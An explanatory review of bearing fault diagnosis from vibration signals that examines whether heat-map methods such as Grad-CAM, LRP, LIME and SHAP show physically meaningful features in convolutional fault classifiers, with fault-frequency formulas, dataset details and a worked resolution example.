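# Interpretability of convolutional networks in bearing fault diagnosis: do visualisation methods reveal physically meaningful features?

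## How does a damaged bearing show up in a vibration signal?

A rolling-element bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction. It has an inner ring that usually turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still in the housing, and a row of balls or rollers between them, evenly spaced by a cage. Almost every rotating machine contains some. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) puts world production at around ten billion bearings a year and replacements at roughly one billion. Bearings wear out because every passing ball loads the steel beneath it, and after enough passes a flake breaks out of the surface and leaves a pit. Debris can also dent the surface. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) attributes 40 to 70 per cent of failures in electric motors and drives to bearing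 damage.

Bearing fault diagnosis means finding such damage while the machine runs and working out which part of the bearing has it. The usual instrument is an accelerometer, a vibration sensor fixed to the housing that takes thousands of readings a second. Engineers have long analysed these recordings with methods based on the mechanics of the bearing. More recently, researchers have trained convolutional neural networks on labelled examples, with near-perfect accuracy on laboratory recordings. These networks output a class without giving reasons, so many papers add a heat map, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output, and argue from it that the network has learnt the physics of the fault. Whether that argument holds depends on what vibrations the bearing's mechanics produce in the signal, and how much of that comes from the fault.

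### From impact to signal

When a ball bearing has a small pit in the track of its outer ring, the balls roll over the pit one after another as the shaft turns. Each ball dips into the pit and strikes the far edge. This very short impact makes the ring, the housing and whatever is bolted to them vibrate at their natural frequencies, or resonances, which usually lie in the kilohertz range. Damping makes the vibration die away, typically within a few milliseconds, and then the next ball strikes the edge and starts it again.

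Treating each ball's passage over a defect as a single impact is a simplification. In their review of models in the literature, Howard and Hansen describe a low-frequency signal when the ball enters the defect and a high-frequency one when it leaves. These are two separate events when the pit is long, but a single impact is an adequate approximation when it is small.

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, write the simple version as a train of impulses passed through a vibrating structure:

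i(t) = Σₖ aₖ δ(t − kT)

x(t) = h(t) ∗ i(t) = Σₖ aₖ h(t − kT)

Here δ is an idealised instantaneous blow, T is the time between blows and aₖ is the strength of the k-th blow. The impulse response h(t) is what the sensor would record after a single blow of unit strength. The sign ∗ denotes convolution, which here places a copy of h at the time of each blow, scales it by aₖ and adds up the copies. For a single resonance at frequency f_res, a simple choice is h(t) = e^(−t/τ) cos(2πf_res t), a tone that fades with time constant τ. A real recording also contains noise and the machine's other vibrations.

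The spacing T depends on which part of the bearing has the pit, the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. The response h depends mostly on the machine. In the frequency domain, h becomes the transfer function H(f), which gives how strongly the path from defect to sensor passes each frequency. The spectrum of the signal is the spectrum of the impulse train multiplied by H(f). Moving the same damaged bearing to another housing, or moving the accelerometer, changes h but not T. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, 2021), from a group at the bearing manufacturer SKF, treats the resonances, which networks pick up as bright bands, as mainly a property of the test rig's transfer function rather than something unique to the defect.

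The energy in a resonance band carries some information about the damage as well as a lot about the rig. The bearing is part of the structure, and a sharp machined trench causes a harder impact than a worn pit with rounded edges, which changes how strongly each resonance is excited.

### The fault frequencies

The rate of the blows follows from geometry. Suppose the outer ring stands still and the balls roll without sliding. Each ball touches a stationary surface on one side and a moving one on the other, so its centre travels at half the speed of the inner track. The cage, which moves with the balls, therefore turns at a little under half the shaft rate:

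f_cage = (f_r / 2) · (1 − (d/D) cos α)

In this formula f_r is the shaft rate in turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the pitch diameter, that is, the diameter of the circle through the ball centres. The contact angle α measures how far the line of pressure through the ball tilts away from the radial direction, and for an ordinary deep-groove ball bearing engineers set it to zero. During one turn of the cage all n balls pass any fixed point on the outer ring. The inner ring gains on the cage at the rate f_r − f_cage, and a point on it meets n balls for each turn gained. That gives the two fault frequencies, the ball pass frequency of the outer ring (BPFO) and that of the inner ring (BPFI):

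BPFO = (n/2) · f_r · (1 − (d/D) cos α)

BPFI = (n/2) · f_r · (1 + (d/D) cos α)

The standard example is the drive-end bearing in the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) data. It has 9 balls and a ratio d/D of about 0.203. At 1,797 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, so BPFO is 4.5 × 29.95 × 0.797, or about 107 Hz, and BPFI is 4.5 × 29.95 × 1.203, or about 162 Hz. A ball therefore hits a pit in the outer ring every 9.3 milliseconds, or about every 112 samples in a recording with 12,000 samples per second.

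These figures are consistent with the bearing's geometry. The bearing is an SKF 6205, according to *Active Foundational Models for Fault Diagnosis of Electrical Motors* (2023). *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) gives its fault frequencies as 3.585 and 5.415 times the shaft rate. By the formulas, the two multipliers add up to the number of balls, here 9, and their difference divided by 9 equals d/D, here 0.2033. The bearing maker NSK lists 9 balls of 7.938 mm for its own 6205 on its *6205 Series* page. Dividing that ball diameter by 0.2033 gives a pitch diameter of 39 mm.

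A pit in a ball produces its own frequency because the ball spins as it travels. Li and colleagues give the spin rate as 2.357 times the shaft rate, or about 71 Hz here, and the pit can strike either ring.

The balls slide a little as well as roll, so the measured fault frequencies differ from the calculated ones. Decker and colleagues allow for a difference of up to 2 per cent, which gives a range of about 105 to 110 Hz for the outer ring. The fault frequencies are also proportional to shaft speed, whereas the resonances stay roughly constant.

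### Why an engineer looks at the envelope

A fault that produces 107 impacts a second usually leaves little trace at 107 Hz in the ordinary spectrum, the plot of how much energy the signal holds at each frequency. A perfectly regular train of equal impulses has equally strong lines at 107 Hz and all its multiples. The structure's transfer function then scales these lines, leaving the one at 107 Hz weak and those near the structure's resonances strong. The fault's low-frequency lines also overlap with vibration from imbalance, misalignment and other sources at low multiples of the shaft rate.

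In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the blows come at 110 Hz, the resonance is at 3,900 Hz, and the ringing fades with a time constant of 1.1 milliseconds. When this model is worked through without noise, the 35th multiple of 110 Hz, the one nearest the resonance, is about thirteen times as tall as the line at 110 Hz.

Sliding blurs the tall lines near the resonance, so their spacing no longer gives the fault frequency. Li and colleagues let each blow arrive up to 8 samples early or late, at 12,000 samples per second. Eight samples are 7 per cent of the gap between blows, but more than two and a half cycles of the 3,900 Hz ringing. Successive bursts therefore no longer line up crest to crest, and the sharp lines merge into one broad hump. The position of the hump depends on the structure, so it doesn't show which ring has the pit.

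The outline of the bursts is much less sensitive to this jitter. That outline is the envelope, the slowly varying amplitude of the signal. A stripped-down case shows why its spectrum is the better place to look. Let a 3,000 Hz tone swell and fade 107 times a second:

x(t) = (1 + m cos(2π·107t)) · cos(2π·3000t)

When multiplied out, this product has spectral lines at 2,893, 3,000 and 3,107 Hz, but none at 107 Hz. Its envelope, for m below 1, is 1 + m cos(2π·107t), which does have a line at 107 Hz. Some papers use radio terms, calling the resonance the carrier frequency and the fault frequency the modulation frequency. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *CS-SHAP* and plot the two frequencies against each other in what they call the cyclic-spectral domain.

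Envelope analysis has three steps. The engineer first filters the signal to a band around a resonance, where the bursts stand out most. Choosing the band takes some judgement. For a rig whose shaft reaches 60 Hz, *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) starts the band at 300 Hz to exclude the first four multiples of shaft speed. The engineer then computes the envelope, usually with the Hilbert transform, which shifts every component of the signal by a quarter of a cycle to produce a companion signal x̂(t). The envelope is √(x(t)² + x̂(t)²). Finally, the engineer computes the spectrum of the envelope, called the envelope spectrum, and looks for peaks at BPFO or BPFI and their multiples.

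Lessmeier and colleagues show envelope analysis succeeding on bearings of a different type, running at 1,500 rpm. With a pit in the outer ring, the envelope spectrum has peaks at 76.25 Hz and its multiples, against a calculated fault frequency of 76.4 Hz. With a pit in the inner ring, the main peak is at 123.3 Hz, against a calculated 123.6 Hz, and it has smaller peaks on both sides at steps of 25 Hz, the shaft rate. These side peaks appear because a pit in the inner ring travels round with the shaft, in and out of the zone where the load presses the balls hardest, so the strengths aₖ rise and fall once per turn.

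The method misses some faults. Wear or pitting that spreads over a long stretch of the track produces broadband vibration, which Lessmeier and colleagues describe as often hard to separate from noise. Decker and colleagues crudely approximated the engineer's judgement with a rule that reports an outer-ring fault whenever BPFO and its multiples hold more than a set share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. On artificially damaged bearings, the rule detected 82 per cent of the faulty signals, and 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. On genuine damage, the figures fell to 75 and 70 per cent, even though Decker and colleagues had tuned the threshold separately for each set. A network that beats this rule by a wide margin must be using information other than strong peaks at BPFO. That information may be valid evidence of damage or an artefact of the recordings.

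### What a convolutional classifier receives

A convolutional network consists of layers of small filters, each a short list of weights, or a small grid if the input is a picture. The network slides each filter along the input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a feature map, which has high values wherever the input resembles the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and pooling steps between layers shrink them, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A final layer turns the remaining values into one score per class, for example healthy, inner-ring fault and outer-ring fault. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the correct class tends to get the highest score. This procedure uses no information about balls or resonances, so the network can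 learn any feature that separates the training classes.

Networks usually receive the signal in one of three forms. The first is the raw signal. Decker and colleagues, for instance, cut some of the CWRU recordings into pieces of 3,000 samples at 48,000 samples per second, each long enough for six or seven outer-ring blows. The second is the spectrum, which shows the resonances well but barely shows the timing of the blows. The third is the spectrogram, which shows signal energy by time and frequency. To make one, a program cuts the signal into short overlapping windows, computes a spectrum for each and sets the spectra side by side as columns.

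The settings of a spectrogram affect which signs of a fault it can show. Liefstingh and colleagues followed common practice and used half a second of signal, windows of 256 samples and an overlap of one half. At 12,000 samples per second, each window lasts 21 milliseconds, long enough for two outer-ring blows, and a new column starts every 10.7 milliseconds. Half a second at 1,797 rpm contains about 54 blows, but the spectrogram has only about 45 columns. It can show the resonances as bright horizontal bands, but not the individual blows. The fault frequency is barely present in such a picture, so a network has little information about it to use.

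### The two main data sets

The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) data, which *Active Foundational Models for Fault Diagnosis of Electrical Motors* calls the most popular in the field, come from a test stand with a 2-horsepower electric motor. The experimenters used electric sparks to erode a single pit, 0.007 to 0.040 inches across (roughly 0.2 to 1 mm), into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They refitted each bearing and recorded it at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower, with accelerometers on the motor housing. The recordings have 12,000 samples per second or, for many drive-end faults, 48,000. An outer-ring pit stays in one place, so its position relative to the load affects the signal, and the experimenters recorded it at 3, 6 and 12 o'clock. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* page puts the load zone at 3 o'clock, but a table of its recordings centres it at 6.

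Shaft speed hardly varies in these recordings, so the fault frequencies hardly change. Many papers also treat each pit size as a separate class. Liefstingh and colleagues, for example, use twelve classes, three of which are outer-ring pits of different sizes. All three have the same BPFO, so a network has to use something other than the fault frequency to tell them apart. The same few damaged bearings also recur at every load, which is another reason a network may not rely on the fault frequency.

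Lessmeier and colleagues designed the Paderborn dataset partly to include real damage as well as artificial damage. They tested 32 ball bearings of type 6203, each with 8 balls. Six were healthy, twelve had artificial damage made with sparks, a drill or an electric engraver, and fourteen had real damage from accelerated lifetime tests, in which heavy load and thin oil wore the bearings out early. The test rig ran at 1,500 or 900 rpm, with two levels of torque and two of radial force, and the vibration sensor delivered 64,000 samples per second. Each bearing has twenty recordings of four seconds at each of four operating settings.

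| Data set and speed | Shaft rate | BPFO | BPFI | Time between outer-ring blows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU drive end, 1,797 rpm | 29.95 Hz | 107.4 Hz | 162.2 Hz | 9.3 ms |
| CWRU drive end, 1,730 rpm | 28.8 Hz | 103.4 Hz | 156.1 Hz | 9.7 ms |
| Paderborn, 1,500 rpm | 25 Hz | 76.4 Hz | 123.6 Hz | 13.1 ms |
| Paderborn, 900 rpm | 15 Hz | 45.8 Hz | 74.2 Hz | 21.8 ms |

### Three tests of a physically meaningful feature

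When a paper calls a network's features physically meaningful, it may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

A heat map is plausible if it highlights what an engineer would look at. On an envelope spectrum, this means BPFO and its multiples. On a raw signal it means the bursts, and on a spectrogram perhaps a resonance band. Anyone who knows the bearing and the shaft speed can check this from the map alone.

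A heat map is faithful if it agrees with what the network's output depends on. Checking this requires an intervention, such as altering the highlighted part of the input and seeing whether the output changes more than it does after an equal alteration elsewhere. A map can be plausible without being faithful. The bursts have the highest amplitude in a faulty signal, so a method that only highlighted high-amplitude samples would produce a convincing map for any network, even an untrained one. Conversely, a map that highlights electrical hum from the motor looks wrong to an engineer but may accurately describe a network that has learned to rely on hum.

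The third test is whether the feature would still mark the same fault on another machine. Even a faithful heat map cannot establish this. A network that relies on a band around 3 kHz may have a plausible and faithful map and still fail on a bearing in a different housing, because the band came from h(t). A fault frequency in hertz can also mislead on another machine. A Paderborn bearing running at 1,300 rpm has an inner-ring fault frequency of 107 Hz, the same as the outer-ring fault frequency of the CWRU bearing at 1,797 rpm. A network that had learnt to associate 107 Hz with an outer-ring fault would therefore misdiagnose the Paderborn bearing, even though the feature it had learnt was physically meaningful. The number of impacts per shaft revolution does transfer if it is interpreted using the geometry of the particular bearing, but a network that receives only a stretch of vibration signal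 has to infer the shaft speed before it can use that number.

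## How do heat-map methods work on a convolutional fault classifier?

A program computes a heat map from a trained network, one recording and one class. Methods define influence on the network's output differently, so two methods can give different maps for the same network and recording. None of them uses the bearing's geometry or the shaft speed, so if a map agrees with fault physics, the agreement comes from the network, the recording or a side effect of the method.

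In the formulas below, x₁ to x_N are the values of the input, which may be samples of a raw signal, lines of a spectrum or pixels of a spectrogram. The network's score for class c is y_c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Many methods explain the score y_c, because the probability p_c can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

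### The plain gradient

The simplest measure of influence is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw what they called saliency maps of photographs. Close to a given recording, the network behaves roughly like a linear function:

y_c(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂y_c/∂xᵢ

Here b is a constant, and the derivatives gᵢ are evaluated at that recording. The heat map shows |gᵢ|. A high value means that a small change in that sample or pixel would change the score a lot. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used in training, computes all N derivatives in one backward pass, so the map takes very little computation. The user picks the class and decides whether to keep the sign of gᵢ. Some users also multiply gᵢ by xᵢ, which gives more weight to the high-amplitude parts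 of a signal.

The gradient's weakness is that it describes only small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and most convolutional networks apply it after each layer. As x increases from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A fault classifier can behave the same way. If the outer-ring score stops rising once a resonance band is strong enough, the gradient for that band is zero in a recording of a badly damaged bearing, where the band is most obvious.

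### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the actual one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + s(x − x′)) ds

The neutral input x′ is the baseline, s runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recording, and gᵢ(…) is the gradient at that point of the path. For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions add up to y_c(x) − y_c(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in score, and using more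 points if they don't.

The baseline is difficult to choose. For photographs it is usually a black image. The obvious equivalent for a raw vibration signal is a signal of zeros, and the path then runs through quieter copies of the same recording. The choice is harder for spectrograms. In the bearing study used as the worked example further on, Liefstingh and colleagues take the logarithm of the energy and rescale each spectrogram to fill the whole range of values. Zero then marks the quietest point of that spectrogram, and an image of all zeros does not resemble the spectrogram of any machine. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, recommend a physically meaningful reference such as healthy operation at the same speed and load. That makes good sense for spectra, but two raw recordings have no common starting point,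 so the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ depends on where they were cut.

Integrated Gradients is the only one of a group of related methods that satisfies a certain set of mathematical axioms, and papers sometimes cite this as a reason to trust it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof of this uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also don't determine which baseline to use.

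### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the score instead of derivatives. It starts by giving the chosen class a relevance equal to its score y_c. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in one layer and Rᵢ that of neuron i in the layer below. The contribution zᵢⱼ is the output of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and h runs over all the neurons that feed j. If a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and −1, their sum is 2 and the two sources get relevances of 3 and −1. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1 and the relevances become 60 and −58. A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator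 to limit this effect. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, compared versions of LRP on vibration spectra and chose the basic rule, LRP-Z, because its maps were clearer.

LRP costs about as much as a gradient. Its main drawback is that the result depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. A simplified form of an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows this. For inputs that are not negative, these two networks always give the same output:

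f = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂)

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both. The LRP rule gives the same values for f but 2 and −1 for g. Two bearing classifiers that give the same output for every possible recording could therefore have different LRP maps.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. They alter the input and record what happens to the output.

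Occlusion is the most direct heat-map method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The same method can mask a stretch of samples in a vibration signal or a band of frequencies in a spectrum. A half-second recording at 12,000 samples per second has 6,000 samples, so moving the mask 50 samples at a time requires about 120 runs of the network.

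The size of the patch matters a great deal for bearings. Half a second of the CWRU outer-ring fault signal contains about 54 impacts, spaced 9.3 milliseconds apart, so a patch shorter than that spacing removes at most one. The score may hardly move even if the network relies entirely on the impacts, because about 53 remain. The filler also matters, because a stretch of zeros has abrupt edges that the network may treat as impacts. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that a score can fall just because the training data contained no such input.

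LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, alters many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model around one prediction. For a vibration signal, the program first cuts the input into M parts, for example time segments or frequency bands. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts replaced by a filler. A list z of ones and zeros records which parts each copy keeps. Finally it fits a linear function to the network's outputs f(z) by choosing the coefficients β that minimise

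Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − β₀ − Σₘ βₘzₘ]²

with weights π(z) = exp(−d(z)²/σ²)

Here d(z) is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with that distance. The coefficient βₘ is the heat-map value of part m. Many versions add a penalty on large coefficients.

LIME requires the user to choose the parts, the filler, σ and the number of copies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds the choice between fitting the probability p_c and fitting the score y_c. The score is better suited to a linear function, but changes in it are less informative about the final decision. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different map. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this among several sources of uncertainty.

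Mey and Neufeld adapted LIME to spectra from a motor with and without an imbalance. They filled each replaced band with the same band from a recording of the opposite class, rather than with zeros or noise. Real data are a more natural filler than zeros. They also fitted one explanation to the whole data set instead of one per recording. The numbers of segments and features still strongly affected the result, so they computed maps for many settings and averaged them. Averaging gives a steadier map but doesn't identify which setting was right.

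SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The players are the M parts of the input, and part i receives its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the network's output when only those parts keep their values. The formula averages the effect of adding part i over all the orders in which the parts could be added. To compute f(S), the program usually fills in the missing parts with values from background recordings. The values φᵢ add up to the difference between the output for this recording and the average output for the background.

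One common way to estimate them, KernelSHAP, uses the same linear fit as LIME with a different weight. For a copy that keeps m of the M parts, the weight is

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, m) · m · (M − m)]

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts from M. Copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing count most. Twenty frequency bands already allow 1,048,576 combinations, so programs sample them, and treating every sample of a raw signal as a player is hopeless without further shortcuts.

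SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when each is correct by its own definition. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value attributes half to each input, because the output stays at zero if only one of them is raised from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

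### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) appears in papers on machine faults more often than most of these methods. It scores positions in a feature map rather than in the input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for photographs (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). It has four steps.

The program runs the network on the input and stores the feature maps A¹, A², … of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It then backpropagates from the class score to that layer and averages the gradient over each map:

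w_k = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of map k in row i and column j, Z is the number of positions in the map, and the weight w_k measures how strongly map k as a whole favours class c. Next, the program adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ w_k Aᵏ)

Finally, it enlarges L to the size of the input by interpolation and lays it over the picture.

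Suppose one feature map has the value 4 along a band at 3 kHz and zero elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5. Another has the value 6 at low frequencies and zero elsewhere, with a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 in the 3 kHz band and −1.2 at low frequencies, so only the 3 kHz band remains after the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU to show the evidence for the class. As a result, a standard Grad-CAM map for "outer-ring fault" can't show anything that counted against an outer-ring fault.

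The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The choice of layer is important. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and detail, and they found that maps from earlier layers distinguish classes less well.

Averaging the gradient over the whole feature map discards information about position. *CDAF*, a paper on faults in marine diesel engines, objects that this treats every position as equally important and produces a coarse heat map. The problem is more serious for spectrograms than for photographs, because vertical position in a spectrogram represents frequency, while an object in a photograph is the same object wherever it appears. A filter that responds to bright horizontal bands may raise the score for an outer-ring fault when the band lies at 3 kHz and lower it when the band lies at 1 kHz. The two gradients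 then largely cancel in the average, and the band can vanish from the heat map even though the network depends on it. LayerCAM, a later variant, avoids the averaging by multiplying the activation at each position by the positive gradient there. *A Conditional Dual-Branch Cross-Fusion Network with Cross-Modal Attention* uses it on engine vibration.

### Changes for vibration signals

Many fault classifiers take a raw signal or a spectrum instead of an image, and their filters slide along one axis only. Grad-CAM applies directly to these networks. Each feature map is a row of values Aᵏᵢ, the average is taken over i alone, and the result is a curve along time or frequency. *Integrated Explainable Diagnosis of Gear Wear Faults* uses Grad-CAM with a one-dimensional network of this kind. Mey and Neufeld gave their network one spectrum at a time while the motor sped up. They arranged the resulting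 curves by shaft speed, so a resonance appears as a straight line at constant frequency, while anything tied to the rotation changes frequency with the speed.

Pooling limits how fine the curve can be. If a network takes a raw signal at 12,000 samples per second and its layers shrink it by a factor of 128, the last feature map has one value every 10.7 milliseconds, which is longer than the 9.3 milliseconds between outer-ring impacts. A layer nearer the input, where the signal has shrunk by a factor of only 16, has one value every 1.3 milliseconds, or about seven per interval between impacts.

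*Multilayer Grad-CAM* (2023), from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, addresses this loss of resolution. It computes an activation map for several convolutional layers and combines them in a weighted sum, which in outline is

L = Σₗ λₗ · U(Lₗ)

where Lₗ is the map from layer l, U enlarges it to the size of the input, and λₗ is the weight of the layer. The paper reports maps that pick out repeated impulses in time and the fault frequency in the frequency domain. The extra detail comes from the early layers, though, and their feature maps still look much like the signal itself. A sharp row of impulses in the combined map may partly be a filtered copy of the waveform.

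Very accurate classifiers cause another difficulty. If a program backpropagates from the probability p_c, confident predictions leave almost no gradient. With two classes,

∂p₁/∂Aᵏᵢ = p₁(1 − p₁) · ∂(y₁ − y₂)/∂Aᵏᵢ

At p₁ = 0.95 the factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.0475, and at p₁ = 0.9999999 it is about 0.0000001. Because the factor is the same for every feature map, rescaling the heat map cancels the shrinkage until the numbers become too small for the computer's arithmetic and the map goes blank. Networks that score close to 100 per cent on laboratory bearings are particularly prone to this.

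Mey and Neufeld used label smoothing to keep the gradient from vanishing. Training targets are normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, so the network can always reduce its error by becoming more confident. They changed the targets to 0.95 and 0.05. The error is then smallest when the correct class's score leads by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and a larger lead increases the error. Label smoothing must be applied during training, so the map explains a network that was deliberately made less confident. For a network already in service, backpropagating from y_c avoids the softmax problem without retraining.

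Neither step helps where the flat part of a ReLU inside the network blocks the gradient. Yang, Karimi and Gelman (2023), in *An explainable intelligence fault diagnosis framework for rotating machinery*, show a blank Grad-CAM map from a gearbox network and attribute such failures to saturation. They turned to a smoothed form of Score-CAM, which needs no gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the input, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask Hₖ:

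w_k = f(x ∘ Hₖ) − f(x_b)

The sign ∘ means value-by-value multiplication, f is the network's output for the class, and x_b is a baseline input. The weights then combine the feature maps as in Grad-CAM. The smoothed form adds noise to each feature map several times and averages the resulting weights. Multiplying a raw signal by a mask that rises and falls has the side effect of changing the signal's envelope, which is where an engineer would look for the fault.

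### What each map costs

| Method | Runs of the network for one map | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward, one backward | Class; sign or size |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Baseline; number of steps |
| LRP | One forward, one backward | Rule for sharing relevance |
| Occlusion | One forward per patch position | Patch size; step; filler |
| LIME | One forward per altered copy | Parts; filler; σ; number of copies |
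| SHAP | Up to 2ᴹ sets of parts, each with several background recordings | Parts; background; sampling |
| Grad-CAM | One forward, part of one backward | Layer; class |
| Score-CAM | One forward per feature map, plus the baseline | Layer; baseline |

These computing demands matter little in a laboratory but a lot on a small processor bolted to a machine. Tang and colleagues suggest scoring whole frequency bands instead of single samples, and producing the maps that need more computation only after an alarm.

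The choice of method can affect whether a heat map is readable. On spectrum images from electric motors, *Fault Detection in Induction Machines Using Learning Models* found a consistent pattern within a class from the plain gradient, but not from LIME or Integrated Gradients. A consistent map is easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily show what the network relied on.

The analyst also chooses how to turn scores into colours. Mey and Neufeld rescaled all their scores to run from 0 to 1, dropped negative scores for Grad-CAM and LRP, and needed a logarithmic colour scale to make the LRP maps legible. If a program scales each map to its own maximum, every map has a bright spot, even one whose raw scores are all tiny.

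### A worked example of resolution

Liefstingh and colleagues list all the settings needed to calculate how much detail a Grad-CAM map of a CWRU bearing spectrogram can contain. The calculation below uses their settings but does not come from their paper.

Their half-second spectrogram, described earlier, has 45 columns, 10.7 milliseconds apart. Its 129 rows are 46.9 Hz apart and reach up to 6,000 Hz. The program then resizes this grid to 112 by 112 pixels. Liefstingh and colleagues trained a simple network, whose last convolutional layer has feature maps of 37 by 37, and a larger one with maps of 56 by 56. Dividing 500 milliseconds and 6,000 Hz by these numbers gives the size of a cell:

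| Stage | Rows × columns | Time per cell | Frequency per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 129 × 45 | 10.7 ms | 46.9 Hz |
| Resized picture | 112 × 112 | 4.5 ms | 53.6 Hz |
| Grad-CAM map, simple network | 37 × 37 | 13.5 ms | 162 Hz |
| Grad-CAM map, larger network | 56 × 56 | 8.9 ms | 107 Hz |

To separate outer-ring impacts 9.3 milliseconds apart, a map needs at least one bright and one dark cell per impact, so its cells can be no longer than about 4.7 milliseconds. The cells in both Grad-CAM maps are much longer than that. The resized picture's extra columns add no timing detail, even though they make its resolution look sufficient, because they are interpolated between spectrogram columns 10.7 milliseconds apart, each of which already blends 21 milliseconds of signal.

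Neighbouring cells in the map are also not fully independent, because they depend on overlapping patches of the input. In the simple network, the map comes after two layers of 3 by 3 filters, a 3 by 3 pooling step and another layer of 3 by 3 filters. Each value in it therefore depends on a patch of 13 by 13 pixels, which covers about 700 Hz and 58 milliseconds, long enough for six outer-ring impacts.

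The spectrogram still contains a faint trace of the impacts, but at the wrong rate. Liefstingh and colleagues use a window that fades out towards its ends, so a column has slightly more energy when an impact falls in the middle of the window. For very short bursts, the energy varies by about 17 per cent either side of its mean. There are 107.4 impacts a second and 93.75 columns a second, so the energy ripples at the difference, about 13.6 Hz. Vertical stripes in the heat map could follow this ripple, but they would be 73 milliseconds apart, and an engineer who measured that spacing would get the wrong fault frequency.

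A resonance is much easier to show. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the resonance rings at 3,900 Hz and fades with a time constant of 1.1 milliseconds, which makes it about 290 Hz wide at half its peak power. Each cell of the 37 by 37 map is 162 Hz tall, so the resonance band is nearly two cells tall, and it runs across the map's whole width. The multiples of the fault frequency inside the band are only 107 Hz apart, too close for the cells to separate. Such a map can show that the network responds to a resonance band, but neither of its axes can show the spacing that identifies an outer-ring fault.

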